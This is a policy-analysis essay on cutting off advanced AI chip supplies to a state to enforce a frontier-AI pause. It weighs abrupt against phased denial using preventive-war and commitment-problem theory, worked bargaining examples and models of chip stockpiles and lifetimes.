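# Abrupt or gradual chip denial: stockpiles, closing windows and the incentive to act now

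## How chip denial works and why its timing matters

Chip denial means cutting off a state's supply of advanced AI chips, or of the parts and machines needed to make them. The United States has partially denied chips to China since October 2022. Researchers and AI executives have since proposed using chip denial to support an agreement between states to halt or limit work on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. The states that agreed, called the coalition, could withhold chips from a state that continued the work, called the target. The halt may be a temporary pause, which ends on a set date or once some condition holds.

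A coalition could cut off a state's chip supply overnight or over several years. The pace matters because a state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to act while it is still strong. A gradual cutoff leaves the target with more chips and more time, and it is unclear whether that makes the target calmer or more dangerous.

### Chips, memory and the machines behind them

Training and running a large AI model both consist mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An accelerator is a chip built for that work. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while an accelerator such as Nvidia's H200 does thousands. The arithmetic units sit idle if the numbers do not reach them quickly enough, so manufacturers package stacks of fast memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. A country that can make good processors but no HBM cannot make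 good accelerators in quantity.

China is close to that position. *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, in The Information, reported that the country's leading memory maker had begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, and that this could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI processors. But *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026. By then Huawei, the Chinese firm behind the Ascend accelerators, was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Outsiders can only guess how much of it is newly made and how much comes from memory bought earlier.

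Advanced accelerators depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs the best-known ones and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM. ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this chain with the trade in nuclear goods. Each item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that control nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip chain have between one and three. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those five governments could run a denial policy on their own. Writing in September 2024, Belfield also thought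 China was years if not decades away from a domestic supply, though the news about HBM makes "decades" hard to defend.

### How an export control works

An export control bars companies from shipping certain goods to certain buyers without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the rules on chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is typical in form, although it loosened the controls on China.

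The export rule sets two performance thresholds. One is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, calculated by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The other is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. If a chip exceeds either threshold, officials apply a presumption of denial, which means they will normally refuse the licence. If it falls below both, as Nvidia's H200 does, they now decide case by case and attach conditions. For instance, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published.

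A coalition that wanted to tighten controls could use the same tools, by lowering a threshold or restoring the presumption of denial. American law lets the bureau make these changes without warning, because it exempts such rules from the usual requirements to propose a draft, take public comment and delay the effective date.

Controls on shipments to a country leave two gaps, foreign subsidiaries and rented chips, and the bureau has tried to close both. Under its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to another country. A Chinese developer can also train a model on rented chips in a foreign data centre, and the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced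 a rule against that in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance for Chinese-headquartered customers in one data centre or a linked group, or about 570 chips at January's ceiling. A target's usable computing power includes what it rents, so a coalition can reduce it without affecting the chips inside the target's borders.

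### Why a coalition might deny chips

If only some states stop AI development, the rest catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China halted together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next contender would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore imposes export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against states that don't join. If those controls fail, members move on to sanctions and then to other ways of disrupting those states' AI development.

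China helps lead the coalition in that plan, but it is the target in most other proposals. Belfield imagines a "Secure Chips Agreement" among American allies, who would withhold the best chips from any state without approved AI safeguards and restore access once it complied. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual slowdown. They think this threat is necessary because China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

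In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls for a slowdown that would begin in democratic countries and later extend to authoritarian ones as far as possible. He argues that coordination could give safety work more time without sacrificing the American lead. The same essay asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and Beijing's reply was hostile, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Nine months earlier, Chhabra (2025) had testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. That testimony argued for staying ahead and did not envisage a pause. A Chinese official who reads both documents has little reason to believe that chip denial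 in the name of a pause would end when the pause does.

A small state outside an American and Chinese coalition would have few chips and little prospect of resisting chip denial. Timing matters most when the target is China, which has a large stock of chips, a chip industry and nuclear weapons.

### What the target could do

The target could submit by joining the pause and accepting inspection to get its chips back. The coalition wants this response, but it is attractive to the target only if it believes the promise of renewed supply.

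A target of chip denial could wait, because the chips already in its data centres keep working and the coalition denying it more may split or lose interest. It loses least by waiting when it holds a large stock of chips or expects the pause to be short.

A country denied chips could build its own supply, and CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an early part of such an effort. Belfield adds that it could also smuggle chips or research algorithms that need less computing, but replies that existing controls already encourage all three responses. Known smuggling was fairly small at the time. A full cut-off during a pause would strengthen the incentive for all three, so the record under partial controls is a weak guide to what would happen.

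The target could also use force or sabotage. Capturing a chip factory would gain it little, because the plant would soon need foreign parts, materials and engineers. But destroying one would stop the flow of chips to everybody, and a target with full warehouses or factories of its own might lose less than others. The target might attack the coalition's data centres for the same reason.

A fifth option, which needs no violence, is for the target to use all its chips to train the most capable AI it can before its position worsens. Scher and colleagues' own plan leaves existing chips in place under monitoring, and they acknowledge that a state that broke out of the agreement might move fast enough to leave the others little time to stop it. They think that if the members instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. "Acting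 now" can thus mean war, sabotage or a crash programme, and a stock of chips helps most directly with the crash programme.

### Three dates

A chip cut-off has at least three dates, though discussions of chip denial often treat it as a single moment. The date of expectation is when the target comes to believe that denial is coming. The legal date is when the rule takes effect. The date of loss is when the target's usable computing power falls below what it would have been had supply continued.

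The rule on rented computing shows how the effects of chip denial can be spread over time. The rule was long awaited, and The Information reported on it before it was law in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, so those it affects had time to prepare. The bureau announced it on 15 November 2026 and it took effect on the 19th. Even then, certain shipments already on their way had 30 days' grace, according to Morrison Foerster's guide. Data centres already serving large Chinese customers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and those that failed faced restrictions on future exports. Some Chinese developers may lose no rented capacity until months after the rule took effect, though others may lose it sooner if a nervous data centre operator drops them.

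A country can also lose access to chips without any new law. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China while it still had permission to sell them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 18 November. When controls loosen, expectations also change before the law does. President Trump announced that the H200 could go to China five weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), dated 13 January.

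Stockpiling lengthens the delay between an export control taking legal effect and the target losing computing capacity. An export control stops the flow of new chips but usually doesn't affect those already installed. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that under the May 2026 guidance, even data centres that might have received chips without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice. A target without a stockpile stops expanding its capacity when the control takes effect, and loses capacity later as its chips fail. A target with a stockpile of accelerators, or of HBM for its own factories to package, can keep expanding after the control takes effect.

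Belfield doubts that stockpiling helps for long, arguing that state-of-the-art chips are "hard to stockpile" because each generation is out of date within years or even months, and a company without new ones drops out of the race. That is a good argument about a race, but during a pause the leaders are supposed to slow down or stop, so old chips fall behind more slowly. Scher and colleagues also measure the danger differently, by the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a target's researchers kept up that pace, the same stockpile could do the work of one nine times its size after two years.

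### Abrupt or phased, with or without warning

Chip denial is abrupt if it takes full legal effect in one step and phased if it does so in several. Either can come with or without warning, which makes four cases.

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | The whole denial takes effect at once, on a day the target did not foresee. The target keeps what it already has. | The whole denial takes effect at once, on a day the target knows. It can buy freely until then. |
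| **Phased** | Steps arrive on days the target cannot predict. Between them it can buy whatever is still legal. | Steps follow a published schedule. The target can buy ahead of each one and plan around the last. |

Real controls fit the table loosely. The American rules of October 2023 were one step in a longer series, and exporters had about a month before the rules took effect on 17 November. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg relayed press reports that further updates would follow at least once a year. Morrison Foerster's guide describes the controls since October 2022 as expanding in fits and starts. After two or three steps of a phased policy without a schedule, the target expects another, even if it doesn't know when. A published schedule can instead lead the target to expect controls that are not enforced. Exporters were due to comply with most requirements of the AI Diffusion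 Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, from that May, but in the same month the new administration announced that it would not enforce them.

There is a reasonable case that phased denial is less escalatory than abrupt denial. Each step is too small to be worth a war by itself. The target has time to develop its own supply, which reduces the loss it expects once denial is complete, and both sides can bargain between steps. Officials in the target state who advise patience can cite these points.

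The opposite case starts from the same facts. A schedule lets the target predict when its position will be weakest, and the target holds the most chips in the months before the last step. It then faces a closing window, a period in which it can still act on terms that it expects to lose. This creates a now-or-never incentive, the extra reason to act at once that comes from expecting to be worse off later. Such incentives are studied in the theory of preventive war, which concerns wars that states start to avoid a weaker position later. An abrupt cut without warning gives the target no deadline to anticipate and no chance to stockpile extra chips. But it also leaves no time for bargaining, and it creates its own time pressure because the chips the target already holds will wear out.

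The target's incentive to act early depends heavily on how many chips it can stockpile and whether it believes the last step will really come. What it could gain by acting early matters at least as much. A target could gain from moving first if it were able to secure its chip supply by force or reach a decisive AI system before its stock ran down. Otherwise, it would still face the same shortage, along with a war or a failed crash programme.

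## When an expected loss of power gives a reason to act now

Levy (1987) argues in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that leaders have a motive for preventive war when they think their state's military power is declining relative to a rising adversary's and fear the consequences. The motive should be stronger when they expect a faster decline, a wider eventual gap or a higher risk of war later. Their chance of victory also matters. Because the decline is relative, a target of chip denial could add computing power every year and still have this motive if the coalition added more.

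Preventive war differs from pre-emption, which Levy defines in a later commentary as a response to an attack that a state believes to be imminent, made to gain the advantages of moving first. A target would be pre-empting if it fired first because it thought bombers were about to destroy its data centres. It would be acting preventively if it saw no attack coming but started a crash AI programme because its chips would be far inferior in three years. The pace of chip denial mostly affects the second kind of decision.

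Writers call a closing window a window of opportunity. During a window of vulnerability, others can threaten or pressure a state more easily than before. A single decline can produce both, one after the other. *Putin's Preventive War*, by the political scientist Barry Posen, argues that Russia's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022 was consistent with preventive logic, and rejects the common view that the war was a bid for imperial expansion. According to a summary by India's World, Russian leaders saw a vulnerability coming as Ukraine's army grew and its ties with NATO deepened, and a brief opportunity while their own forces could still change the balance. A target of chip denial that was relying on its stockpile of chips would be in a similar position.

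States often let such opportunities pass. *Windows of opportunity* (1984), by the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, asks whether states jump through them. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although everyone knew the monopoly would end. Germany stayed at peace in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan, and went to war in 1914 against a stronger Russia. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), however, quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's verdict that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Taylor's verdict covers only wars, so it leaves out the declines that ended peacefully.

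### Why a promise may not be enough

A declining state has reason to worry, but that alone does not explain why it would fight. War is costly, so there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how this idea has come to dominate the field since the mid-1990s, with standard textbooks now treating war as a failure of bargaining. The puzzle is why the rising side does not offer the declining side enough to keep it peaceful.

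Fearon's answer is a commitment problem: the two sides could find a bargain that both prefer to war, but one of them could not be trusted to keep it once it was stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out four premises behind this:

- Two sides are dividing a benefit that arrives year after year, and neither can bind itself to a future division.
- Each can use some form of power to lock in an expected share.
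- Using that power destroys part of the benefit.
- The amount that each side could lock in changes over time.

Chip denial fits these premises fairly well. The coalition and the target are dividing access to advanced chips and influence over how AI develops, and no court could make the coalition keep a promise to resume supply. The target could try to lock in a share by war, sabotage or a crash programme, all of which are expensive. If denial works, each of those options will be worth less to the target next year than it is today.

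The coalition therefore has to offer enough concessions to persuade the target to wait while it is still strong. It can concede only so much in the first year, so most of the concessions have to come later, when the coalition will be strong enough to withhold them. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states know the rising one's guarantee will be worthless once it is dominant. The target can foresee this, so it may act before the coalition becomes dominant.

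In Fearon's model, each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. The declining state can still have a reason to act now, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on that oil. A state that depends on a few foreign suppliers for its chips can fear the same kind of leverage without expecting an attack.

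The target also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the coalition would gain no leverage from the delay, and the target would not need to fight now. But the coalition knows that fighting will be a poor choice for the target next year.

Pre-emption works through the same mechanism over a shorter period. A state that talks instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and Powell treats that as a sudden shift of power. Suppose that attacking first, rather than second, raises a side's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and that the two sides' combined losses from a war would equal only 20% of the value of the stake. Then no division of the stake would keep both from attacking. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common, since even in July 1914 Europe's leaders did not reason this way.

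### A worked example

A short calculation shows when a target would rather fight than wait. Suppose everything the two sides dispute is worth 1 a year. Governments usually care less about next year than about this one, so suppose also that each year counts for a fraction d = 0.9 of the year before. A benefit of 1 a year for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − d) = 10.

Assume that whoever wins a war takes the whole benefit from then on. If the target's chance of winning is p, and war costs it c years of the disputed value, then fighting now is worth:

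p/(1 − d) − c

With p = 0.6 and c = 1, that comes to 6 − 1 = 5.0.

If the target waits, it gets some share s of this year's benefit. Next year the coalition will be stronger and will offer just enough to prevent a war, so from then on the target can expect only what fighting would be worth to it at that point. Let p′ be its chance of winning next year. The target fights now if:

p/(1 − d) − c > s + d × [p′/(1 − d) − c]

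This is Fearon's condition from the declining side's perspective, except that Fearon sets s to 1, the most the rising side could hand over in a single year.

Suppose denial will cut the target's chance of winning to 0.3 by next year. Fighting will then be worth only 3 − 1 = 2. Even if the coalition gives up the entire benefit this year, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the target fights now.

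The target does so even though a better deal exists. A share of 0.6 every year forever would be worth 6.0 to the target. The coalition would keep 4.0, more than the 3.0 it could expect from a war that also cost it 1. But once the target's chance of winning had dropped to 0.3, the coalition could cut that share to 0.2 and the target would still gain nothing by fighting, so the target has no reason to believe a promise of 0.6.

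If the target's chance of winning instead falls by only 0.05 a year, fighting next year will be worth 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, slightly more than the 5 from fighting now, so the target waits. But it waits only if the coalition gives up nearly everything in the first year. If the target's share stays at 0.6 this year, waiting is worth 0.6 + 4.05 = 4.65, and it fights despite the slow decline.

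Rearranging the condition gives the smallest share that keeps the peace this year:

p + d(p − p′)/(1 − d) − (1 − d)c

With the numbers above, this is 0.5 plus nine times the expected fall in p. A target that expected no decline would settle for half the benefit, and each percentage point of expected decline raises the share it requires by nine points. If its share stays at 0.6, it will tolerate a decline of about 1.1 points a year, and p would take 27 years to fall from 0.6 to 0.3 at that rate. If the coalition can give up the whole benefit, the target will tolerate a decline of about 5.6 points in the first year. Slowing the decline helps a great deal, but mainly because it reduces the compensation the target requires to an amount the coalition can offer.

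A coalition that only stretched out its schedule would thus be close to the 4.65 case. It could also offer compensation, such as trade concessions, security guarantees or access to AI services that run on the coalition's own chips. Continued chip sales during the phase-out would count too, but they would add to the stock the target could use to act.

The example assumes that the coalition drives the hardest bargain it can every year. Powell calculates the most that a rising side could credibly offer, which is everything except what it could get by fighting next year. If war costs the coalition 1 too, its best credible offer in the sudden case is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 4.6, still less than the 5.0 from fighting. In the gradual case, the best offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 3.5) = 6.85 if the two sides look only one year ahead. A generous coalition would therefore have much more room to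 keep the peace during a gradual decline, but even its best offer would not prevent war if the decline were sudden.

### Whether a slow decline is safe

Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. Whether a slow shift can also lead to war depends on how much the two sides care about the future.

If d rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the target cares more about later years. The slow decline stays at 0.05 a year. A permanent benefit of 1 a year is then worth 20, so fighting today is worth 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11, and fighting next year will be worth 10. Even if the target gets the whole benefit this year, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, which is less than the value of fighting today. The same decline that an impatient target would accept without fighting leads a patient one to go to war, because the patient target gives more weight to all the bad years at the end.

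A more generous coalition doesn't solve this, because small annual losses add up. Suppose the target's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over six years and then stays there. The coalition could take nothing from the second year to the sixth, then fight with a 70% chance of winning. In the second year, that option is worth about 10.1 of the 20 available, so the coalition would never accept less. The target can then get at most 9.9 from the second year onward, which makes waiting worth about 10.4 today, compared with 11 for fighting. Looking only one year ahead would have put the best offer at 12.4 and wrongly predicted peace.

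Gradual chip denial can also cause a sudden loss of power. Powell considers territory containing a mountain pass or a river, where a small concession causes a jump in the other side's military strength. In that model, if the two sides are patient enough, a jump of any size can lead to war. Chip supply could have similar thresholds. If a frontier training run needs a minimum number of working accelerators, a target might lose a few per cent of its capacity each year with little effect and then lose the ability to do such runs. Its leaders would pay more attention to when they would lose that ability than to the dates in the export rules.

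Expected losses from war, by contrast, strongly reduce the target's incentive to fight. In the sudden case, with d back at 0.9, the target stops wanting to fight once war would lose it five years' worth of the disputed value. Fighting now is then worth only 1.0, which the target could also get from a single year in which the coalition gave up everything. In a war between nuclear powers, either side could lose far more than five years' worth of anything they might dispute about chips, which is a good reason to doubt that chip denial alone, whether sudden or gradual, would make China start a major war.

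But Powell's premises cover any costly act that locks in a share, including coups and civil wars. A crash AI programme could be such an act. In that case, p is the chance that the programme gives the target a lasting advantage, and c is its cost, including any retaliation. That cost could be far lower than the cost of a war, so a target that would never go to war over chips might still start a crash programme.

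### Bargaining over the decline itself

The decline discussed so far is outside both sides' control, like one caused by a rival's population growth, but in chip denial the coalition chooses to cause it. Fearon suggested that a rising state might give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, and Chadefaux (2011) modeled that idea in *Bargaining over power*. In the model, two states bargain over a territory and over the resources that decide who would win a war. In the basic version they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been, because a state that gives up strength now cannot demand as much later, which makes its promise of moderation believable.

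Chadefaux cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The American fleet was on course to overtake the British one, and the United States proposed the settlement, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Britain might not have fought anyway, so the treaty is weak evidence that bargaining prevented a war. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, is a closer parallel to chips. France and Germany put their coal and steel industries, both vital to war, under a common authority that could monitor and fine them, so German industry could grow without alarming France as much.

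A coalition could try something similar by leaving the target a substantial, monitored stock of accelerators, or by giving up part of its own lead. Chips suit this bargain because negotiators can count them and divide them into small lots. If the target already held the chips it needed, it would not have to trust a promise about future supply, but the coalition would have to worry about what the target might do with them.

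Chadefaux also identifies conditions under which such bargains fail. Some capabilities, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, do not come in small pieces, and a decisive AI system might not either. Resources that bring prosperity as well as power are harder to give up. China, for example, might refuse to slow its economy merely to reassure its neighbours. AI chips clearly bring both. Bargains can also break down when more than two players are involved, and the chip coalition would need at least five governments.

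A bargain is also harder to reach when the declining side is more patient than the rising one. The declining side wants large concessions now to protect its future, and a rising side that cares little about the future won't make them. Chadefaux suggests that autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones, which would make a declining autocracy especially dangerous. China facing a coalition of democracies would fit that description. But nobody can observe a government's discount rate, and Chadefaux warns against inferring it from regime type.

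In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article in which he and Alexandre Debs argue that large, rapid shifts in power rarely come from economic growth and usually come from military investments a state chooses to make. They argue that war requires some doubt about what the other side is doing. If rivals can see the choice perfectly, a state that knows its investment would provoke a preventive war does not make it, and peace holds.

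For chips, this suggests that a coalition would not openly announce a denial if it were sure the target would fight over it. If it went ahead publicly, it would have judged that the target would accept the loss. That judgment might be wrong, and hidden stocks make such a mistake more likely. Secrecy about a crash programme could also lead the coalition to strike at a programme that it only suspected.

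Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows why a state might keep its strength secret even when openness could help it. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not explain its reasons for confidence without giving away its plans. A target with a large secret stock of chips would face a similar problem, since revealing the stock might win it better terms but would also show the coalition what to restrict next.

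Preventive motives usually work alongside other causes. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but Fearon notes that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. The fear made them more willing to risk a war that began for other reasons. An expected loss of chips might similarly make a target bolder in a crisis over something else.

### Chip denial as a substitute for war

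In an AI race, the coalition may also have a preventive motive, because it fears what the target will be able to do later. In *Sanctions and Preventive War*, McCormack and Pascoe (2017) argue that a state facing a rising rival can use sanctions instead of attacking, because sanctions can slow a shift in power that would otherwise lead it to start a preventive war. On this view, a coalition that denies chips is less likely to bomb data centres.

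Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* describes a model in which sanctions hurt both economies and shift military power towards the state that imposes them. The rival keeps rising if the sanctions are too weak, but may arm quickly or attack before they take effect if they are too severe. Moderate sanctions sharply reduce the chance of war in the model.

The Digest's main example is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran depended on Western weapons and parts, and by the end of the war only 12 of its original 500 helicopters were working. It had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war. Iran's defence budget and armed forces had grown greatly before the sanctions, but a large arsenal was of limited use without spare parts. The case shows that denial can wear down a military force, but it is much weaker evidence that moderate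 sanctions keep the peace, because Iran was already fighting Iraq and had little hope of forcing the United States to resume supplies.

McCormack and Pascoe's argument suggests a way to judge how much denial is moderate. If the target is gaining on the coalition, denial that only cancels those gains leaves the target's chance of winning unchanged. In the worked example, a target in that position would settle for half the benefit. Denial that goes further makes the target weaker each year and increases what it must be offered to keep the peace. A coalition that had stopped frontier work would need enough denial to stop the target from catching up, and anything beyond that would add to the target's reasons to act early. But neither side can measure the balance very well, and each is likely to think it is falling behind.

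Cutting trade may also reduce the cost of war. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) applies a model of trade, diplomacy and war to Russia and Ukraine, and finds that Ukraine's economic separation from Russia after 2014 reduced its exposure to the economic damage of a war but raised the likelihood of conflict. If chip denial were part of a wider break in trade, the target would have less to lose by fighting. In the worked example, halving the cost of war from 1 to 0.5 is enough to make fighting and waiting equal in the gradual case, at 5.5 each, even if the coalition gives up the entire benefit in the first year.

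## How a stockpile changes the size and date of the loss

The preventive-war calculation took the target's yearly loss of strength as given. With chips, that loss depends on how many the target already has, how quickly they go out of use and how many the coalition adds. Next year's stock is:

S × (1 − r) + D + M

Here S is this year's stock, r is the fraction of it that the target retires in a year, D is domestic output and M is imports. Cutting off chips reduces M, at once or in steps, but does not reduce the existing stock.

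The stock is measured in computing power because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, measures different chips in "H100-equivalents". A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3.

### An invented case

Suppose the target has a chip stock of 100, retires 20% of it a year and makes 10 a year at home. The coalition has 500, and either holds its stock at 500 by replacing only what wears out or doubles it every year. Under the phased cut, the target imports 60 in the first year, 40 in the second and 20 in the third.

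| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's stock, abrupt cut | 100 | 90 | 82 | 75.6 |
| Target's stock, phased cut | 100 | 150 | 170 | 166 |
| As a share of a paused coalition's, abrupt | 20% | 18% | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| As a share of a paused coalition's, phased | 20% | 30% | 34% | 33.2% |
| As a share of a doubling coalition's, abrupt | 20% | 9% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| As a share of a doubling coalition's, phased | 20% | 15% | 8.5% | 4.2% |

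If imports had continued at 60 a year, the target would have had 150, 190 and 222 in the first, second and third years. The abrupt cut leaves it 60 short of that in the first year and about 146 short by the third. The phased cut causes no shortfall in the first year, then one of 20 in the second and 56 in the third, so the loss starts a year later and is less than half as large by the third year.

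When the phased target's decline comes, it is steeper. In the fourth year, with no imports left, its stock drops from 166 to 142.8. Against a paused coalition, its share of the chips falls by 4.6 percentage points that year, whereas the abrupt cut never lowers a target's share by more than two points in a year, because 20% of a large stock is more than 20% of a small one. If a target's chance of success roughly follows its share of the chips, the preventive-war calculation implies that the phased target could be harder to satisfy at the end of the phase-out than the abruptly cut target was on the day of the cut.

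Hoarding makes the decline even steeper. If the target could buy all 120 units of imports in the first year, its stock would reach 210 units, then fall to 178 and 152.4 over the next two years. The target would start with 42% of a paused coalition's computing power and lose more than six percentage points in the following year.

### The coalition's own growth

Against a coalition that doubles every year, the target's share would fall from 20% to 5.6% by the third year even if imports held steady at 60 a year. Phased denial lowers the third-year share to 4.2% and abrupt denial lowers it to 1.9%, so the coalition's growth accounts for most of the decline under either policy.

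However, steady imports fall short of free trade when everyone else is expanding. To stay at 20%, the target would need to import 110 in the first year, 230 in the second and 470 in the third. A fixed quota would therefore in effect deny it chips, even if the coalition called the quota normal supply.

Actual growth is faster than a doubling each year. Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the total had grown 2.6 times in a year. World growth is a fair proxy for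 the coalition's because Epoch AI puts Huawei's output this year at under 4% of Nvidia's.

If the coalition's 500 grew 2.6 times a year, the phased target would have 1.9% of the coalition's computing power by the third year, and the abrupt target would have 0.9%. Even these shares overstate what an old stock can do, because the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year by the same November estimate, nearly twice as fast as raw computing power.

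The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on whether it covers chip purchases as well as frontier training. A coalition could stop training frontier models but keep buying chips for everything else, as most companies would want. The target would then see the coalition build up a reserve of chips that it could use for frontier training as soon as it changed its mind. By the third year of the invented case, the target's share is 2.2 times as large under a phased cut as under an abrupt one, while freezing the coalition's stock makes the share eight times as large. A coalition that wanted to calm the target would do better to limit its own chip purchases than to cut exports more gradually.

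### How long chips last

The 20% retirement rate is also invented, and the evidence on the real rate conflicts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that about 30% of computing power is lost each year. That figure comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, whose 18,688 graphics chips failed after about 2.8 years on average.

Newer chips seem to be much sturdier. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s, an Nvidia accelerator released in 2020, over 895 days. They replaced two of 608 H100s, the next generation, over 146 days, both because of memory failures. The annual replacement rates were about 0.4% and 0.8%, though six failures are too few for precise rates and the chips were busy only about half the time.

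*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces another circulating figure, a 9% annual failure rate, to a misreading. Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and recorded 220 stoppages caused by faulty GPUs or their memory. These stoppages interrupted training, but they were not all permanent failures, since most memory errors clear after a restart.

Owners mostly retire accelerators because better ones are on sale. Google's cloud service withdrew its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, but not because they had stopped working, according to Zeoli. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the engineers of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, run accelerators hard for five or six years and then use them more lightly for several more. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February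 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, according to the blogger Goedecke. A target that could not buy better chips would have even less reason to discard old ones.

Repairs are the weak point of a stockpile. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2–5% a month, and that the vendor had to fix many of the failures. If nobody fixed any of them, a cluster would lose between 22% and 46% of its machines in a year. That is a worst case, because engineers can use parts from one broken server to mend another, but Iran had helicopters grounded in the 1980s because it had lost their supplier.

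For a target with competent repair shops, a wear-out rate of 5% a year seems more realistic than 20%. At 5%, the invented target's stock grows from 100 to about 114 in three years even under a complete and abrupt cut, because its domestic output of 10 a year exceeds what wears out. Denial would still slow that growth, but the target's share would fall only if the coalition's stock grew faster. At *GATE*'s 30%, the target's stock would shrink to 56 over the same three years.

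A chip can become too old to compete while it still works. Epoch AI found that five chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100 of the late 2010s, stayed in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Frontier training here means training that produces one of the ten largest models at the time of publication. A target that hoards a design three years after its release might therefore have a year of frontier use left, though a pause that held would lengthen that.

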